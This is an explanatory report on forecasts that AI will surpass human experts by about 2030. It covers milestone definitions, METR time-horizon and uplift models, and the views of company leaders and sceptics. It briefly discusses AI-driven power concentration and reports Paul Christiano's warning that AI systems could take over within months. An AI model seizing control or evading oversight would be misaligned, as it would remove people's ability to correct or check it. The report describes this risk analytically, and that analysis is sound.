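# Forecasts that AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030 and concentrate power: evidence and expert views

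## What the forecasts claim and how the terms are defined

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often combine two claims. The first is that by around 2030, AI will do nearly all intellectual work better than human experts do. The second is that a few companies, governments or individuals will then gain a degree of control that nobody else can check. The claims are linked because organisations depend on workers who can quit, leak, strike or refuse. A ministry needs officials, an army needs soldiers and analysts, and a software company needs engineers. AI that replaced these people would give whoever controls it abilities that used to require the cooperation of thousands.

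The claim that AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030 reached a wide audience in November 2026, after several well-known forecasters moved their predicted dates much earlier. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts said superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

Either claim could be true without the other. AI might arrive early and concentrate power if one company automates its own research in 2027 and pulls so far ahead that no rival or regulator can catch up. It might also arrive early and leave power spread out, if half a dozen companies in several countries reach expert level within months of each other and some of them publish their models. Even if expert-level AI is decades away, power could become concentrated if a government used surveillance tools no more capable than today's to keep itself in office. Some forecasters want AI to arrive late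 and power to be spread out. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040 and spreading power across more companies and countries, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

### Six milestones

"Outpaces human intelligence" can mean at least six things in current forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines four of them. A fifth comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people with strong forecasting records; the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The sixth, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), comes from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which 2,778 AI researchers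 answered. From roughly weakest to strongest, they are:

| Milestone | Test | Work covered |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Coding at an AI company |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI | AI research |
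| AGI (LEAP) | A commercially available system beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the labour cost | Non-physical work |
| HLMI | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | All work, including manual |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI matches or beats the leading human experts in almost every kind of cognitive task | Cognitive work |
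| Superintelligence | AI is far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Cognitive work |

The order is only rough. HLMI includes manual work, so a system that outperformed every lawyer and physicist but couldn't lay bricks would be top-expert-dominating AI but not HLMI. LEAP's AGI has to be on sale, so a system used only inside the company that built it doesn't count, however capable it is. This matters for the claim about concentrated power, because a company could gain its lead from a model it never releases.

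The first two milestones concern only AI companies, but forecasters care about them because of recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. The AI Futures Project divides that research into coding and "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. An Automated Coder must match a human coding staff while using no more than 5% of the company's compute (the computing power used to train, test and run AI models). A Superhuman AI Researcher must also match the research taste of the company's best human researcher. In some of the project's simulations, superintelligence follows within months, while in others the loop stalls until more compute is available.

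The project defines the highest levels of its scale numerically. Top-expert-dominating AI is a system that could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Superintelligence must exceed the best human by twice the margin by which the best human exceeds the median professional. The project measures both margins in standard deviations, which indicate how rare an ability is in a population. If the best human in a field were 4 standard deviations above the median, a superintelligence would have to be 12 above it. Nobody has a way to test ability at that level, so in practice deciding whether an AI has reached it will be a matter of judgement.

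Other writers use the terms more loosely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, treats AGI as a family of related concepts, and the AI Futures Project has largely stopped using the term. The meaning of "superintelligence" also varies. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) counts a system that can fully automate AI research as one form of superintelligence, though it is only the second-weakest of the six milestones in the table above.

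### Why people who agree can name different dates

Two people who agree on every fact about AI progress can still give different dates for the arrival of human-level AI, because they may be dating different events. An engineer might give the year when an AI company first has a human-level system running on its own machines, while an economist might give the year when such systems visibly change wages and employment. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability exists, organisations build it into everyday products and work, and society measurably changes. In their example, a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, though software spreads faster than motors and wiring did, and ChatGPT had 100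 million users within two months.

Most technical forecasts are about the first stage. AI Impacts told its respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", but their answers still varied widely with the wording of the question. The survey's combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, while a second group, asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, gave the same chance by 2116. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so some of the difference between published dates must come from phrasing, and a difference of a few years between two surveys means very little.

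Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement between forecasters. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation Patel (2026) published in late November, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expected superintelligence in 2027, and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave 2040 as his median for full automation. Those dates answer different questions, but the two men also disagreed on a shared one. Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil traces this disagreement to whether AI research can keep accelerating for long on a fixed stock of compute.

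### How to read a forecast

A forecast of this kind spreads probability over many years. The single year in a headline is usually the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published these dates for the Automated Coder in August, before the November revisions:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
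|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians differ by about two years, but the 90% dates differ by forty. Lifland's median is 2030, but quoting only that year leaves out the one-in-ten chance he gave to a date after October 2070.

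The mode is the single most likely year. It usually falls before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) built a detailed scenario around the year they then thought most likely. Many readers took 2027 for a firm prediction, and the group later added a note explaining that their medians were somewhat later.

Forecasters can also fix the year and give the probability. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%, depending on the forecaster. People answer the two formats differently, although in principle both carry the same information. AI Impacts therefore asked half of its respondents for years and the other half for probabilities, then fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

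Many forecasts depend on a condition that people tend to omit when they repeat them. The November figures from Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, so someone who expected governments to impose a pause could accept the figures and still predict a later date. LEAP's median expert, polled in April and May 2026, gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. If we treat these medians as one person's view, the unconditional chance is 20% (0.8 × 0.25) by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The unconditional median is then in the late 2050s, several years later than the 2050 date people usually quote.

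### Time horizon, uplift and open weights

The best-known measure behind these forecasts is the time horizon, which rates an AI by the length of task it can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to the results to estimate how the agent's chance of success changes with the time a task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The 80% horizon, which requires an 80% chance of success, is shorter. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and reported that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 110 minutes with models such as OpenAI's o3.

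A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the AI usually finishes much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so the odds on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an agent running GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

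In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, while horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. The error bars are also wide. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Long-range forecasts depend more on the shape of the trend than on any one model's score. The AI Futures Project's model has a parameter for how much easier or harder each successive doubling of the horizon gets. Changing it can shift the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to estimate it.

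Partly for that reason, the project now gives more weight to uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a person's or team's work. At an uplift of 2, a week's work takes half a week. A simple version of the forecast in Lifland and colleagues' August update uses only three of Kokotajlo's estimates: coding uplift at AI companies is 2, an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, and uplift minus one doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

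Because AI research also needs compute for experiments, a labour uplift that makes researchers twice as fast doesn't double the pace of discovery. Lifland and colleagues used estimates from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, to calculate that AI was making overall progress at the company 1.7 times as fast. This is a much stronger claim than a labour uplift of 1.7. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully retrace the estimate.

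Compute also limits how many copies of a finished model anyone can run, even if the model is open-weight. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and the developer can't take it back, but a company with a million chips can still run far more copies than a university with a hundred.

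### What AI can do in December 2026

AI is now strongest at software and other technical work that a computer can check. In late November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models were quickly getting better at the skills AI research requires, and that those skills were becoming harder to measure. METR had already warned in May, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The forecasters' own predictions suggest what AI still can't do. Kokotajlo, one of the most bullish, thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not to come in 2027, and he lists the large amounts of data AI needs for learning among its present limitations. Erdil expects that by next year AI will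 be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

### What counts as power concentration

Power concentration is a shift of economic, political or military control to a small group that others can no longer check. A company that grows rich because customers like its AI has gained power, but it doesn't meet this definition as long as courts, competitors and elected governments can restrain it.

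In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs offer a stricter definition for the worst cases. Following the sociologist Max Weber, they define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours even when others resist. They call concentration extreme only when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire such power, that actor or group uses it to disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Many alarming stories about AI meet the first condition but include little about whether the outcome could be contested or reversed.

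Power could become concentrated in a firm, a state or a single leader. A firm could capture most of the income that used to go to workers, or control AI services that governments and industries can't do without and dictate terms to them. A state could use AI against its own citizens, through automated surveillance and policing, or against other states, through a military lead that makes their defences ineffective. Efforts to limit corporate power may increase state power, as when a government seizes a company's models and gains control of them itself.

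The single leader is a separate case because rulers have always depended on other people to govern. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have relied on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might join a coup, and that company heads have relied on boards and executives in much the same way. AI systems loyal to one person could do the work of these people. A country might then formally keep its army, ministries and laws while the people in its institutions lost the ability to refuse the leader's orders.

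## The case that AI will pass human experts by about 2030

Most people who expect AI to overtake human experts by about 2030 make the same argument. The measured ability of AI, above all in software, has grown exponentially for years. If that growth continues, AI will soon do most of the work of AI research, beginning with the programming. This will speed up the research, which will then give AI the abilities it still lacks. No new kind of AI is needed, but each stage has to lead to the next. Heads of AI companies have for years predicted when AI will overtake experts, and forecasters outside the companies have tried to calculate the date.

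### What company leaders have predicted

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and three thousand is December 2032. In October 2025 he said OpenAI aimed to have an AI with the skills of a research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away, and that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them.

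Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI", meaning a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. In October 2024 he wrote that it could come as early as 2026. In January 2026 he wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away, but could also take considerably longer.

Elon Musk, whose companies develop the Grok models, gives the earliest forecasts, one of which has already proved wrong. In spring 2024 he expected AI to be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he moved that date to the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest, and expected AI to surpass all of humanity combined around 2030 or 2031.

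Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is the most cautious of the four. Also at Davos in January 2026, he gave a 50% chance that AI would have all the cognitive capabilities of humans by the end of the decade. He expected AI to match humans first in coding and mathematics, because a computer can check the answers. He expected natural science to take longer, because testing ideas requires experiments and AI still couldn't come up with the right question.

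All four have a commercial interest in these dates, though that doesn't make the dates wrong. Their companies need enormous sums for chips and data centres, and investors are more willing to fund a transformation three years away than one thirty years away. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found company leaders only a little too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so he isn't a neutral judge. His finding also comes from short-term forecasts. If three-year forecasts slipped in the same proportion, the predicted developments could take up to nine years.

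In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, as quoted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The threshold requires that overall capabilities improve twice as fast as in the best sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and that AI be a plausible cause. Securities law punishes false statements in such a filing, so this is better evidence than a remark at a conference. But companies also use these filings to list everything that might go wrong, and Anthropic said only that it "may" meet the threshold.

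### The trend in time horizons

Forecasters outside the companies have relied most on METR's time horizons. In January, METR (2026) repeated its original calculation with a larger set of tasks and found that time horizons had doubled every 196 days over the full period, close to the roughly seven months estimated from the old tasks. For models released since 2023, the change of tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131, making recent progress look considerably faster.

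The pace of progress has surprised even people who study it professionally. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. By March, she thought this was much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR had by then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier.

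Dates around 2030 come from extending this line. A working year is roughly 2,000 hours, which is 7.4 doublings above 12 hours. At 131 days per doubling, AI would reach a one-year horizon in autumn 2028; at 196 days, in early 2030. The doubling time matters more than the exact score of any one model. The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but at the faster rate this only moves the date between late 2027 and early 2029.

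The interval is so wide because the strongest models now fail very few of the test's tasks. The test has few long tasks, and for many of them METR has only an estimate of how long a person would need. METR considers scores above 16 hours unreliable, and in that range a few lucky or unlucky runs on a handful of tasks could move a score by days.

Two re-analyses from the autumn tested how well the trend holds up under different analytical choices. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The estimates of individual horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more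 skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models moving through the easier range would have risen quickly on METR's chart without improving as much as the chart suggests. Today's best models are well past that range, and at their level difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, so the finding casts more doubt on past growth than on the latest scores.

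Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, also found strong evidence that progress has sped up since 2023 on three of the four capability measures it compared. The likely cause is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Two straight lines, the second steeper, fitted these measures best, which suggests that progress switched to a faster but steady pace. The later stages of the argument require continuous acceleration, which these measures don't yet show.

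METR has tried to make its tests able to measure more capable models. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that take people far longer and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models do worse on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

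The benchmark may also overstate how well AI does ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated METR horizons with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. If that gap stayed constant, it would only delay the forecast. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 22 months at the faster rate, so a one-year horizon on real work would come in 2030 instead of 2028. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, and if he's right, horizons are also growing more slowly on real work than on the benchmark.

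METR has looked for signs that the growth is levelling off and found none so far. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve to the data, partly because the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential and small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. That resemblance also means the data can't rule out a later plateau.

### Calculating when AI takes over the coding

Forecasters can't work out from a long time horizon alone when AI will replace programmers. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This helped bring his median forecast forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Kokotajlo and his coauthors had conceded that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to the milestone, and had turned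 to uplift instead.

The simple version of their uplift model, which gave May 2028 with Kokotajlo's inputs, comes down to one formula. It subtracts one from each uplift because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference:

months = doubling time × log₂[(target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]

By his figures, uplift is now 2 and the amount above 1 doubles every 5 months, so reaching his target of 20 would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Uplift would reach 3 in January 2027, 5 in June, 9 in November and 17 in April 2028, then pass 20 in May.

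All three inputs involve a good deal of judgement. Lifland and colleagues report that Kokotajlo took 1.04 as roughly a lower bound for present uplift, based on a METR study of software developers that found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought those figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. At the high end, Anthropic's staff put their average uplift at 4 in an April survey. The average had been 1.25 seven months earlier, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Correcting for an unusually strong model gives 3.5 months, and Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly because he deferred to researchers who sensed slower growth.

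Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 34 | June 2029 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Target uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

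The forecast time remaining is proportional to the doubling time, so an error in the doubling time changes it by the same percentage. The target matters much less because the model uses its logarithm, and raising it by more than half delays the date by only four months. This is the model's main advantage over forecasts based on time horizons, where forecasters disagreed by large factors about the target and also about whether the trend would bend upwards. Even pessimistic inputs give a date before 2030, provided that growth stays exponential until it reaches 20. No company has yet reached the last part of that growth, when AI would have to handle the difficult coding work that remains.

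The project's full model adds limits on compute and feedback from automated research. Forecasters then adjust its output by hand. In August, Eli Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead thought the model was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

### The November 2026 revision

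Three months later, Lifland and colleagues replaced those forecasts. Assuming no slowdown, they all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher at some point in 2027, and they put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which the group took its estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up.

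They reached their dates by several methods:

| Method | What it projects forward | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of AI progress, carried on until AI's research judgement is good enough | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
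| Uplift per unit of capability | How much more uplift each further gain in benchmark scores brings | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Acceleration through better software alone | During 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulations that match the estimated 1.7-fold pace | February 2027 |

The research-taste method is the strongest evidence of these for the 2030 claim, because it projects the recent pace forward with no further acceleration and still gives a date of 2027. A sceptic who doubts that AI can keep speeding up its own development would need a different objection to this method, such as that benchmark gains don't translate into research judgement.

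The February date deserves less weight. To get it, the group ran its existing model many times with different assumptions and kept the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given a speed-up that large a probability of less than 4%. The date therefore rests on a small share of unusually fast runs. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the predictions moved later. A result to which the model gave such a low probability is also a reason to doubt the model's structure, including its predictions for after November.

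The authors accept much of this. They published quickly, and they warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they think it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusions. They tried other parameter values and structures to find the fault in their earlier model, but reached no strong conclusion about where it had gone wrong.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project pushed its date for full coding automation back by three to five years, largely because it expected AI to speed up progress less before then. The METR assessment contradicted that expectation. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reported that when the group reconstructed its *AI 2027* scenario, the 1.7-fold pace came in about April 2027, five months later than METR's figures imply. The project had thus moved away from its earlier 2025 view shortly before new evidence partly supported that view.

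Nearly all the methods draw on one company, and several share the same estimate, so their agreement on 2027 is weaker evidence than six independent calculations would be. The project has no AI product to sell, but in the November post it calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra reached a similar conclusion four days earlier by a different calculation. She estimated that if AI is roughly doubling Anthropic's overall progress, the company's researchers must be working about ten times faster.

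Overall capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains that researchers discover, so their growth rates add. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of growth a year. To double total growth from two units to four while training compute still contributes one, research has to contribute three, so discovery must run three times as fast. Other plausible shares give somewhat different answers, and Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

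Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard economic formula that raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results, and she gives labour and experiment compute equal weight. With compute held fixed, the pace of discovery then grows with the square root of labour. Making discovery two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour, and she raises the upper figure to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

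If a tenfold speed-up brings better models sooner, and those models speed researchers up again, progress compounds. A naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year, by late 2027. The timeline in the August calculation would also shorten drastically. If coding uplift alone were already tenfold, it would be only about one doubling short of Kokotajlo's target, and an Automated Coder would arrive around April 2027.

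"Naively" is Cotra's own word, and her date holds only if the acceleration compounds. She calls the tenfold estimate very uncertain and thinks substantially more or less is plausible. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version. The formula that makes today's uplift look so large is also a reason for caution, because it makes further acceleration harder. If discovery grows with the square root of labour, the next doubling of its pace takes four times as much effective labour, plus extra for the harder ideas, unless the company also gets more compute for experiments. The acceleration therefore compounds only if each new generation of models raises uplift by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of progress.

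### From AI research to every other field

An AI that excels at AI research could still be a poor doctor, negotiator or chemist. Forecasters who expect superintelligence soon answer that teaching AI other work is itself an AI research problem, and that a company with thousands of tireless expert researchers would solve it quickly. Mowshowitz argues that once a Superhuman AI Researcher exists, its owners will use it to build better AI and soon have a system that dominates every field. The AI Futures Model likewise treats top-expert-dominating AI as a later milestone in the same progression.

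Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that disagreements about superintelligence are mostly about what happens after AI automates AI research. People who forecast later dates often accept that this automation may happen, but they expect outside limits to slow progress afterwards, such as the need to collect data in fields where little exists. He finds such a bottleneck plausible but doesn't claim to have settled the question, and he argues that evidence of faster research at Anthropic doesn't help settle it. He isn't dismissing the acceleration, since he had already largely endorsed METR's findings.

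Such limits would weaken forecasts of superintelligence in 2027 more than forecasts for 2030. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived at the end of 2027, its owners would have two or three years before the later date to gather data, run trials and train models on unfamiliar work. The 2030 forecast could still be right if this final stage were slow, but not if it took a decade.

Mowshowitz is more cautious about 2027 than the AI Futures Project. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development. He thinks the November revisions went in the right direction but worries that some people are taking them too far too fast. He also thinks forecasters should have made many of these changes months earlier, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about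 their own pace.

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, gave one of the strongest warnings that month. In three days of talks and an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said very rapid progress was close. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Christiano was describing a risk he considers serious enough to act on, not giving a median date for superintelligence.

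Patel's change of mind is notable because he had been a prominent doubter. In June 2025 he argued that AGI wasn't close because models couldn't learn on the job as a new employee does, and he put the chance that they could do so by 2032 at 50%. Mowshowitz reports that by November 2026 Patel expected superintelligence by 2030.

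## The case that human-level AI will take longer or change society slowly

One reason people give for expecting later dates is Patel's old objection that AI models can't learn on the job. Some researchers think present methods lack an ability that more computing power won't supply. Others expect AI to improve quickly but think hospitals, courts and companies will need decades to reorganise around it. Others accept that AI will soon do most AI research but doubt that superintelligence will follow quickly. Sarma and colleagues divide expert disagreement along the same lines, into capability, diffusion and take-off. They add that people in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

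Evidence against one of these objections may not weaken the others. AI's mathematical results in 2026 are evidence against some claims about what AI can't do, but they are irrelevant to how fast a hospital can change.

### Separating direction from speed and scale

In November 2026 the philosopher Dan Williams tried to work out how much of the case for early superintelligence a careful sceptic has to accept. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, splits that case into three claims. Each combines a direction, which he thinks sceptics should mostly grant, with a speed and scale that they can dispute:

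| Claim | Direction | Disputed speed and scale |
|---|---|---|
| AI will improve itself | AI does more of the work of building AI | It does most of that work within a few years, and progress speeds up dramatically |
| Superintelligence is near | AI overtakes people at more and more cognitive tasks | It soon far exceeds the most capable people at virtually all of them |
| Society will be transformed | AI changes how people live and work | A century of technological progress might fit into a decade |

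Williams leans towards what he calls responsible scepticism, which avoids dismissing today's systems as fancy autocomplete, confidently predicting that deep learning is about to hit a wall, or assuming that human thought depends on something no machine could reproduce. A responsible sceptic can still argue that AI might improve itself more slowly than the AI Futures Project expects, that superintelligence might be patchier and weaker, and that society might change more gradually. Williams knows of no conclusive argument even for these more modest claims, so he thinks the chance that the early forecasters are right should weigh heavily in public decisions.

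Williams doubts the forecast partly because extraordinary things rarely happen, and superintelligence within a few years would bring the largest and fastest transformation in history. That is a good reason to start from a low probability, but evidence can raise a low probability quickly. Suppose a sceptic starts at 2%, then sees evidence ten times as likely if the forecast is right as if it is wrong. The odds rise from 1:49 to about 1:5, which is a probability of about 17%. Williams also concedes that recent surprises have favoured those who expect rapid progress. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025.

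### The argument that present methods lack something essential

Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known advocate of this view. He left Meta and founded AMI Labs to build "world models", systems that predict how their actions will affect the physical world. He therefore has a product to promote, as do the company leaders who predict early dates. At a summit in July 2026, he explained why he considers large language models a dead end (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026).

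LeCun supports his view with a calculation, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, set out in November. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (a token is roughly a word) at about three bytes each. That makes 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds up to 100, and it takes in almost all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with some 2 megabytes a second arriving through the optic nerve:

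16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

By this estimate, a small child has seen as much raw data as there is in the text used to train the largest models. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, because text leaves out most of what people know about objects, causes and space.

Bytes are a poor measure of what anyone learns, though. Most of what a child sees in one second repeats the second before, and people born blind grow up just as intelligent with almost none of this data. LeCun could fairly answer that they still move around and handle things, and that this is what matters. But even if he is right about text, that doesn't show that today's AI systems will stall, because companies now also train them on images and by trial and error on tasks that a computer can grade.

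Language models now complete software tasks that take people many hours, which is evidence against an argument he made in 2023. He argued that they couldn't produce long pieces of correct work, because they write one token at a time. If each token has probability *e* of taking the answer off course for good, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 0.005% for 10,000. If the formula described today's models, such long tasks would be close to impossible for them. But it assumes that no error can be undone, and today's models can test their work, find a mistake and go back.

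LeCun now grants that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, where he thinks sequences are predictable. He said so in Seoul in October, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), and argued that most of the real world is much harder to predict than language. He said a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere and in all conditions.

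Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks lack a different ingredient, symbolic methods, which apply explicit rules as ordinary software does. His 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* has proved a poor forecast, and Williams links to it as an example of the prediction a responsible sceptic should avoid. But Marcus thinks the way AI has advanced since then supports his argument for symbolic methods. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which turned unfamiliar puzzle games into compact logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking them. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" and said the key unknown was how robust the ability is.

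Astra is stronger evidence for Marcus's claim that symbols are valuable than for his claim that neural networks are limited. OpenAI has explained little about how the system works, as Marcus complains. If the model learned to write symbolic rules through ordinary training, current methods can produce what he said they lacked.

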